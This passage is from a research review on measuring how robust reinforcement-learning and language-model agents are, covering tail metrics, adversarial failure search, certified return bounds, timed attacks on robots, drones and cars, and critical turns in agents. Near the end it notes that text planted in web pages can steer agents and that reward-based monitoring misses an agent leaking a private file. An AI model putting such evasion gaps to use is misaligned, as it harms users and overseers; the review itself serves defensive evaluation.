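The return at a single percentile is less reliable. In the first task, slightly fewer than 5% of the episodes fail, so the fifth-percentile return is 100 while the fourth-percentile return is 0. Mohan and colleagues list CVaR and a worst-percentile return among the metrics their software supports, but report only the area under the curve.

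Tail averages can still miss very rare failures. If one episode in 10,000 returns 0 and the rest return 100, the worst 5% still average 99.8. Most tests of 1,000 episodes would include no failures.

#### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs

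$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}956.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes in a row without a failure. The usual rule of thumb for the number of episodes needed is three divided by the failure rate. Many experiments in this field average over only ten episodes, or a few hundred.

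Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this limit with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. In the median case, the trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

#### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial posture or the shape of a racetrack. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples of failure, so they trained the network on data from weaker versions of the agent, saved during training. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

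For the humanoid, this search found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a driving agent in TORCS, the medians were 5 and 1,000. The humanoid search took about six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours. A simpler method, which retried the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, was also often faster than random testing. But for one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

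A search that looks for failures finds them more often than they occur in normal use, so its raw failure rate overestimates the real one. Uesato and colleagues correct this by weighting each failure by the probability of its starting conditions in normal use divided by their probability in the test.

The same correction would work for the timing of faults. Suppose one random step in each episode goes wrong, so the failure rate in the task with five decisive steps is 1%. A tester suspects 50 steps, which include all five decisive ones, and tests only those. The policy now fails in 10% of the tests. Each of these steps is ten times as likely to go wrong in the tests as in normal use, so each failure counts as a tenth, and the estimate is again 1%. If some decisive steps are outside the 50, the estimate will be too low, so a careful tester would give every step some chance of selection.

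With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, while random testing needed about 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no way to choose between those 36. The adversarial estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

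The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. It also searches only naturally occurring situations, without perturbing observations. It can therefore show how often an agent will fail in normal use and which starting conditions are dangerous, but not how few wrong actions an attacker would need to cause a failure.

### Guaranteed lower limits

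Unlike an attack test, a mathematical certificate can put a lower limit on the worst-case return. Some certificates guarantee that no allowed perturbation changes the action at a given step. If this holds at every step, the return can't change either. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the resulting limit on the return becomes useless or impractical to compute. (This is a different Kumar from the one who compared offline learning with behavioural cloning.)

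They therefore certify the return of the whole episode and let some actions change. The attacker gets a single budget $B$ for the episode and can spend it on one step or spread it over many:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}\le B,$$

where $\lVert\delta_t\rVert$ is the total size of the perturbation at step $t$. As a defence, the agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. Suppose that, with this noise, it reaches some target return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches the target with a probability of at least

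$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This also gives a guarantee for a limited number of perturbed steps. If an attacker perturbs at most $k$ observations by at most $\epsilon$ each, the total size of the perturbations is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$, which replaces $B$. For $p=0.99$ and $\epsilon=\sigma/2$, the agent reaches its target with probability at least 91% after four perturbations, 63% after 16 and 25% after 36. The guarantee holds whichever steps the attacker chooses, so it can be computed without knowing which steps are decisive.

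In CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the defended policies had a higher certified return than undefended policies achieved under an actual attack. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the defended policies, the loss in return was much smaller than the certified worst case. They couldn't tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong. Its worst case is a one-step game in which a single perturbation decides the outcome, so it treats damage as if it were as concentrated as possible. In a full game, one perturbation can usually spoil only one point, and an attacker has to add more perturbation to spoil others. The certificate can't account for this, so it underestimates robustness most when damage is spread out.

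Wu and colleagues allow the attacker a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ at every step instead of one budget for the episode. One of their bounds contains the term $\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ for an episode of $H$ steps, which matches Kumar and colleagues' formula when $k$, the number of perturbed steps, equals $H$. The square root is about 22 for 500 steps and 2.2 for five, so by the same formula, a guarantee limited to five perturbed steps could allow perturbations ten times as large as one covering all 500.

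In a deterministic game, Wu and colleagues can also compute a lower bound on a policy's return by searching. They work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, follow every resulting course of the game, and take the lowest return. The search grows quickly with the size of the perturbation, and in Pong it gave a useful bound only for small perturbations. Policies with the same return under an actual attack sometimes had very different certified returns, meaning the minimum returns that could be guaranteed for them.

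### When the average is the right score

If faults are random, the mean return is the right measure of expected performance. An engineer who expects a sensor to drop one reading in 100 has little reason to care which five lost readings would do the most damage. Preparing for the worst case can also make ordinary performance worse. Two of the defences that Mohan and colleagues tested in the lunar-landing game did more harm than the attacks. One clipped unusual readings, and the other tried to detect attacks.

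This defence of averages holds only if the test reproduces the faults that will occur. Independent noise at every step is a poor model of a camera that freezes for half a second, because a run of errors can do damage that isolated ones can't.

The mean can also be hard to measure, even when it is the right quantity to use. Suppose an agent's return is 100 in a normal episode, but one episode in 10,000 ends in an accident with a return of −1,000,000. The true mean is then about zero. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no accident, and the measured mean would then be 100. Uesato and colleagues' search is useful here even if there is no attacker, because it makes the estimate of the mean more accurate.

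### Which score answers which question

| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much do random faults cost on average? | Mean return under realistic faults | Rare, costly failures may not appear in the test |
| How bad are the worst runs? | Conditional value at risk | Depends on the assumed faults and the chosen share of episodes |
| How often does the agent fail badly? | Failure rate from a weighted adversarial search | Can miss kinds of failure that the predictor has not learned |
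| How easily can a perturbation change an action? | Flip rate or certified ratio | Ignores what the change costs |
| How much damage can an attacker do at every step? | Lowest mean return over many attackers | A better attacker may do more |
| How much damage can $k$ perturbations do? | Lowest return found for each $k$ | Also only an upper limit on the worst-case return |
| Does the damage depend on timing? | The same curve next to a matched random control | Does not separate the task's share from poor recovery |
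| What return can no allowed attack prevent? | Certified bound for the whole episode | Often far too low for long episodes |

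## Robots, vehicles and language-model agents in use

Attackers of real machines have far less freedom than experimenters in a simulator, who can change any observation at any step and replay the episode until an attack works. Many real machines also have some protection against brief errors. Small, deliberate disturbances have made a learned controller fail on a physical robot, but they formed a sustained sequence rather than one or two altered steps. For agents built on language models, there is evidence that a minority of turns determines how a run ends, but it comes from changing what the agent does at a turn, not what it reads.

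### What a real attacker needs

To disrupt one chosen step, an attacker has to tamper with a signal entering or leaving the policy. *ASGARD* (2026) describes how this could work on a drone. The policy writes each command to memory, and the motors' controller reads it a moment later. An attacker who can write to that memory replaces the command in between. Checks on the policy's inputs don't detect this, because the observations are genuine. However, an attacker with this much control over the drone's software could probably crash it in simpler ways, without waiting for a decisive moment.

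Physical attacks need less access but are hard to switch on and off. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They consider it unrealistic to give an attacker the whole run in advance, so their attacker sees only a short opening stretch and then adds one fixed patch to every later frame. The patch made the robots fail much more often in simulation and in real environments. Because it stayed in view, the result isn't evidence about attacks on isolated steps.

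*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses an object with a specially designed texture. When optimising the texture, the researchers gave step $t$ of $T$ a weight of $e^{\alpha t/T}$, because a robot arm needs the most precise control near the end of a task. This is a reasonable guess about where the decisive steps are, but the attack includes no test of it.

The attacker also has to recognise a dangerous moment in time to use it, which may be easier than it seems. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes an attacker that learns when to jam a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone failed in every test, even when the attacker's estimates of its motion were very noisy or left out its velocity. Learned timing scored between 0.47 and 0.68 on what appears to be a count of the seconds of jamming before failure, compared with 0.92 for jamming at regular intervals.

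Jamming at regular intervals, regardless of what the drone was doing, also succeeded every time. Choosing the moments reduced the amount of jamming by only a quarter to a half. If the drone could fail only at a few decisive moments, regular jamming should have needed far more. A greedy timing rule scored between 1.75 and 1.86, about twice as bad as regular intervals, so choosing moments by a poor rule can be worse than jamming at regular intervals.

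#### Protections against brief errors

Many machines filter their sensor readings, for example by taking the median of the last five. An attacker then has to falsify readings at three steps instead of one. If a machine has three redundant sensors that vote, the attacker has to falsify two of them at the same moment.

Steering delay and inertia also limit what one command can do. The attacker in the TORCS experiments could choose any steering value for a single step, but a real steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, and a heavy car drifts only slightly in a tenth of a second. A heavy car also takes longer to bring back once it has drifted off course, so slow dynamics protect against isolated errors better than against sustained ones.

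A fallback controller or a hardware interlock can take over when something is clearly wrong. According to *ASGARD*, interlocks are meant for catastrophic faults, such as the complete loss of a motor, and miss small, gradual changes to the commands. These protections make a single large error less useful to an attacker than a longer run of small ones. Training can help defend against the longer runs. *ARMOR* (2025) presents a drone controller trained with information about attacks that is unavailable in flight, and reports safe, stable flight even under kinds of attack not used in its training.

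### A walking robot

The most detailed physical test is in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller had already performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels. A second network, the adversary, learned to make the robot fall by altering the velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees.

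To keep disturbances plausible, Shi and colleagues let each one change by no more than a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second control step. An orientation error therefore needs at least ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, to grow from zero to its maximum of 3 degrees. This limit rules out the one-step attacks that toppled the simulated hopper.

The attack destabilised the robot on flat ground in simulation and in reality, although the experimenters stopped the physical run before the robot hit the floor. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot kept its balance in both settings. During ordinary indoor walking, the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, so errors of this size are realistic, but the particular sequence the adversary produced is much less likely to occur by chance.

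Within these limits, the adversary needed two of the three kinds of disturbance that Shi and colleagues considered, which were false commands, false orientation readings, and pushes on the feet (applied only in simulation). A real attacker would therefore need access to more than one channel, or access to one channel combined with a suitable push.

Another simulation compared a learned adversary with four standard tests that push a robot at random. The target was a simpler controller, and no push exceeded 100 newtons along either axis. The random tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary succeeded every time. The random pushes stayed constant, changed every two seconds or lasted 0.2 seconds, whereas the adversary could change its push at every control step, so the random tests are not a matched control. The difference in results could come from better timing, better direction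 or more frequent changes.

Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use a joystick to topple a simulated robot run by the simpler controller. Three succeeded within the five minutes allowed, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds under their attacks. An adversary with similar information, limited to five changes per second, needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes. The fall therefore took a short burst of coordinated errors, like the bursts that Krish and Rahmati found effective on simulated robots.

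In simulation, the adversary attacked the robot directly on flat ground. When there was a staircase, it first turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall. Turning is harmless in itself, but here it led the robot into the kind of trap that Sun, Zheng and colleagues describe in theory.

Attacks that lower the return don't always cause accidents. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's reward instead of for causing a fall, the robot walked badly but didn't fall. The steps where return is most fragile may therefore not be the steps where the robot is most likely to fall.

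Shi and colleagues continued to train the challenge controller without changing the robot, replacing random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the controller followed commands about as accurately as before. The original weakness was therefore largely in the policy. But retraining can leave a controller vulnerable to other attacks. When they had earlier retrained the simpler controller against pushes from only one side, a new adversary toppled it with pushes from the other.

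### Rare moments in traffic

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that self-driving cars are hard to make safe mainly because safety-critical events are rare in a varied environment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a testing method around this idea by training the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The car's sensors work normally throughout, so the method tests how the car handles difficult traffic rather than false observations.

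The surrounding vehicles learn nothing about crashes from most moments of driving, so Feng and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the risk of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. They called a state critical if a crash was possible by this estimate. They discarded the other steps and joined the critical ones together, so that a reward for a crash reached the decisions that could have caused it.

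In simulated motorway driving, between 99.70% and 99.82% of steps were discarded as non-critical. In the 25-kilometre tests, 0.24% of steps were critical. At 30 metres per second, a drive of that length takes about 8,300 steps of a tenth of a second, so about 20 steps, or two seconds, would be critical. Yet 91% of these drives had at least one critical step, compared with 4% of 400-metre drives on a two-lane road.

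These figures are the strongest evidence that danger in traffic is concentrated, but they don't measure how many steps of a drive are fragile. The measure covers only what other vehicles might do to a car that sees them correctly. A car on an empty road counts as uncritical, even though a false reading from its lane sensor could send it into a ditch. The shares also come from training runs and would change with another measure of risk.

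Even in Feng and colleagues' examples, a crash could depend on more than one moment. In one, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake. After 28 uncritical steps, another car used the opening to change lanes and caused a crash.

Unforgiving states may also be poorly learned because they are rare. A policy trained on ordinary driving encounters few of the moments in traffic when mistakes do the most harm, so it may have the least practice in them. Pouget and colleagues found that a half-trained CartPole policy was already relatively good in the most important states, but a CartPole policy encounters those states in almost every episode.

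#### Timed attacks on driving policies

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) infers from the success of a small-budget attack that a few critical states or time windows account for most failures of driving policies. *Sharpening the Spear* notes that timed attacks in earlier work caused about as many collisions as frequent ones. Without a comparison to the same number of attacks at random times, neither observation shows that the timing mattered.

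Delaying a sensor may be a more realistic attack than altering its readings. *STA* (2026) cites earlier work in which a one-frame delay between a car's camera and its laser scanner cut a standard object-detection score by 88.5%. That work did not measure how the car then drove, and the detection score can't replace a driving test because a large perception error on one frame may not change the car's path if the next frame is correct. Another attack that *STA* cites caused collisions in 97% of cases, but its delays followed a fixed schedule.

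### Aimed attacks and badly timed faults

Sensors also fail by accident. On a 25-kilometre drive like those Feng and colleagues simulated, a one-step fault at a random time has a 0.24% chance of hitting a critical step. An attacker who can watch the traffic could hit one on most drives, so an aimed error is roughly 400 times as likely as a random fault to hit a critical step.

Real faults often last longer than one step. If the 20 critical steps came in a single run, a camera that froze for three seconds would overlap it with a probability of about

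$$\frac{30+20-1}{8{,}333}\approx 0.6\%.$$

That is still a small risk on any one drive, but the rarity of critical moments is not enough to keep a large fleet safe. Over a million drives with one such fault each, about 6,000 freezes would overlap a critical moment. Many of these would end harmlessly, because the car may not need the missing images to avoid a crash.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently of danger. Shi and colleagues point out that their robot's orientation errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. Errors are also most dangerous in those conditions. A test that adds the same amount of random noise at every step would then underestimate the risk of accidents, even if the average amount of noise were right.

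### Critical turns in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model works in turns. In each turn, it reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes an action such as a search query or a command, and receives the result. A turn corresponds to a step in a game, and the model is the policy. The reward, for example for a correct answer, usually comes only at the end, so researchers who train such agents want to know which turns contributed to it.

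Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, studied agents that answer factual questions by searching for information. They define the criticality of a state $s$ as the spread of the final reward when only the action in that state varies:

$$C(s)=\operatorname{std}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[R(s,a')\big].$$

Here $R(s,a')$ is the final reward if the agent takes action $a'$ in state $s$ and then always writes the most probable continuation. The estimate came from returning to the same point in a run, drawing several actions from the model and finishing the run after each one.

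In more than half of the 294 states tested from 70 questions, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward. In around 10% of the states, the reward had a spread above 0.4 across the sampled actions. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this means that between 20% and 80% of those actions lead to success.

Ten per cent of the 294 states is about 29, spread over 70 questions, so more than half of the questions had no highly critical state. A typical run therefore has no single decisive turn. On many questions, the outcome is presumably the same whichever of its usual actions the agent takes at any one turn. The runs were short, with about four states per question, and the pattern may differ in runs of hundreds of turns.

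States before the agent searched or opened a web page were more critical than states before it summarised a page or gave its answer. The first few states also tended to matter more than later ones. Neither pattern was strong enough for Shen and colleagues to identify the critical states by type or position alone.

The training method CARL focuses on states where the model seems uncertain. With a four-billion-parameter model and at most 32 actions per run, it updated the model on 72% fewer actions than a standard method and produced slightly better answers. In a related test with shorter runs, choosing the states at random instead lowered the average score for overlap with the correct answer from 58.4 to 56.2 out of 100. The choice of states clearly helped learning, but by a small margin, and how much a state helps learning is only indirect evidence of how much harm one error there would do.

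#### How sparse are critical turns?

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A state is routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same probability distribution of final rewards. All other states are critical, and the "decision density" $\rho$ is the expected number of critical states in a run divided by its number of turns. For example, a coding agent makes a critical decision when it chooses which file to repair. Once it has decided to look at the failing tests, its chance of success is about the same whether it runs the whole test suite or only those tests.

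Training often goes badly when a method gives every turn in a run the same credit. One explanation is that routine turns are then rewarded or penalized at random, which adds noise but no useful information. The noise grows with the number of routine turns. A method that could judge each turn separately and perfectly would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$.

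Pernot and Retault ran the experiment in an artificial world of doors, where they could set the density of decisions exactly. At a density of 1, the separate judgements gave a ratio 2.3 times as high as shared credit, and at a density of 1/51 it was 17.4 times as high. This 7.6-fold increase is close to the predicted $\sqrt{51}\approx 7.1$. Training with shared credit took about twice as long at the lower density. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments with real language-model agents and note that nobody has measured the density of decisions in such systems.

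Shen and colleagues' figures come close to measuring the share of critical states for search agents, but that share depends on the threshold. About 10% of states are critical if the spread must exceed 0.4, and almost half could be if any noticeable effect counts. Under the strict definition, even a tiny difference between two actions makes a state critical, so a real task might have hardly any routine states.

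#### Separating an action from what follows it

Rewards can vary after a turn even if the action there made no difference. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which an agent needs a tool that isn't available yet. In one group of runs, the agent correctly declined to act every time, but the reward still varied between 0 and 1, with a spread of 0.477, because of what happened later. The rewards alone would have made this turn look important.

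To avoid this mistake, Chen and colleagues let the agent reach a given point, sample several actions there, and then finish the run several times after each action. If $x$ is everything up to that point, $a$ the action and $z$ the score, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x)=\operatorname{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,a]\big)+\mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x,a)\big].$$

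The first part comes from the choice of action and the second from chance afterwards. A turn counts as critical only if the first part is above zero, the score captures the action's whole effect on the task, and some action does better than a reference model's average.

Shen and colleagues remove chance more simply, by always continuing with the most probable text. This takes less computation, but each action then gets only one continuation. Two search queries with the same meaning might lead to different results later, and the earlier turn would look critical only because the queries were worded differently.

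Chen and colleagues studied tasks with a missing tool and tasks with missing information, comparing the turn before the missing item becomes available with the turn after. When a tool was missing, the first part of the variance was larger at the later turn. Training a Gemma model on that turn raised its accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training on the earlier turn lowered it to 9.5%. When information was missing, the earlier turn had the larger variance, and training on it gave the larger improvement, from 43.5% to 47.3%.

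Training another model, Nemotron, on the turn before the missing tool became available also improved accuracy. The comparison was not matched, but the result fits the study's conclusion that the turn worth training depends on the model as well as the task. Criticality in this sense is a property of the task and policy together, so it is closer to fragility than to decisiveness. The benchmark determined the candidate turns in advance, so the experiment can't show how few turns matter in a whole run.

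### Uncertain choices and confident ones

Shen et al. look for critical states where the model is uncertain, while Lin et al. and Qu et al. attacked Atari policies in states where the policies were confident. Both approaches can be right, because training and attacking depend on different features of the same choice.

Suppose one action leads to success and a reward of 1, and another leads to failure and a reward of 0. The table shows how the spread in Shen and colleagues' definition and the loss from a forced error change as the agent becomes more confident in the right action.

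| Chance that the agent picks the wrong action | Spread of the reward | Average loss if an attacker forces the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.999 |

The wrong action is equally bad in every row. If an agent picks it half the time, the state is useful for training because the agent has a lot to learn there, but an attacker gains less because the agent often fails anyway. Once the agent almost always picks the right action, it has little left to learn, and an attack can do much more harm. Successful training can therefore remove a state from Shen and colleagues' list of critical states while making it more attractive to an attacker.

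The policy's confidence in an action also affects how hard the action is to change. A slight change to the input may flip an uncertain choice but not a confident one. The best target for a limited attack could therefore be a state where the policy has intermediate confidence.

An agent's confidence or uncertainty does not measure how much is at stake. The driving policy in Sun and colleagues' experiments was confident on straight roads, where errors did little harm. A language model can also be uncertain when little is at stake, for example because it has many good ways to phrase a query. In Shen and colleagues' data, highly critical states did tend to have higher entropy, with an effect size of 0.42 (0 means no difference). This means that, ties aside, a randomly chosen highly critical state had higher entropy than a less critical one about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected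 by chance.

### Locating the error in a failed run

Another group of studies starts from runs that have already failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. The task is to find this step in the transcript. In systems with several agents, an easier version of the task is to identify only which agent made the error.

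*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposes three ways for a language model to find the mistake in a transcript of a failed task. The model can read the whole transcript at once, judge it one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly halve it, deciding each time which half contains the mistake. For a transcript of 64 steps, halving takes six decisions, while going through it in order can take 64.

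Labels that mark a single mistake step in each failed run are useful for debugging, but they can't show that failures are concentrated. Each failed run gets exactly one such step by definition, even if the agent made ten errors and any two of them would have been enough to cause the failure. The earliest harmful error may also have been easy to correct. If an agent opens the wrong file at turn 5 and has 20 chances to notice, the run fails at least partly because the agent didn't recover.

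An experimenter could test a label by correcting the action at the labelled step and letting the agent continue. If the run then usually succeeds, the step mattered. Having a much stronger agent continue from the uncorrected transcript would show whether the situation was still recoverable.

### From critical turns to harmful inputs

Shen et al. and Chen et al. show that the choice of action at some turns strongly affects the result. As in the games, these decisive turns aren't necessarily fragile. Both studies resampled the agent's actions but left its inputs unchanged, so they don't show that a small change to the input at those turns would ruin the run.

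Conversely, a turn with low criticality can still be an excellent place for an attack. Suppose an agent has to summarise a page that gives the right date of birth. Every sensible summary contains that date, so resampling the summary hardly changes the result. But if an attacker had altered the date, they would all be wrong. Resampling can't detect this danger because all the sampled actions rely on the same true page. The low criticality of reading turns in Shen and colleagues' experiment is therefore no evidence that false information there would be harmless.

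An attacker who plants text in a web page may get access more easily than one who tampers with a robot's sensors, since many language-model agents read pages that anyone can write. The attacker has less control over timing, because the agent decides when to open the page. The text then usually stays in the agent's context and can influence every later turn, much as an altered frame keeps affecting an Atari agent while it remains in the frame stack.

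To test directly whether a language-model agent's fragility is concentrated at a few turns, researchers could save its run at every turn, make one small change to what it reads there, and let it continue. They would need to define "small", for example as one altered fact or a rewording that keeps the meaning. Repeating the same kind of change at randomly chosen turns would show whether the location matters. Forcing the agent to take the resulting action without changing the text would then separate the harm done by the action from the harm done by false information that stays in the context.

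### Where to put monitoring and testing effort

It makes sense to concentrate testing on critical states. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. They estimated its crash rate to a set precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that ordinary traffic would have required about 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. To keep the estimate unbiased, they reweighted the crashes as Uesato and colleagues did failures.

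An operator monitoring an agent has a harder problem, because they have to identify critical turns as they happen. Suppose one turn in ten is highly critical, and entropy follows bell curves of equal width for critical and other turns, far enough apart to match the 71% above. Reviewing the tenth of turns with the highest entropy would then catch about 27% of the critical ones, compared with 10% for the same number of random checks. Entropy would help direct some of the reviewing, but it would not justify ignoring the remaining turns, which would include most of the critical ones.

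Better estimates may become practical. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model comments on each action after a run. The method estimates how good each action was from the change in the agent's action probabilities after it reads the comment. In a small task with a key and a door, where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the method needed about a hundredth as many sample runs as simple averaging. Because it works only after the run, an operator could use it to decide which kinds of turn to watch in future, but not to stop an error in progress.

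Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the turn that matters can change from one model to the next, so after each update an operator would need to measure again which turns matter. Extra checks at a few turns help little if the agent recovers badly from errors wherever they occur, as in the made-up task C.

The final reward also fails to reflect some kinds of harm. An agent could send a private file to a stranger at one turn and still answer the user's question correctly. Resampling that turn would barely change the reward, so the turn would count as routine under every definition of criticality based on the reward. A monitor has to check what each action does outside the task to catch such harm, including at turns that don't affect the answer.
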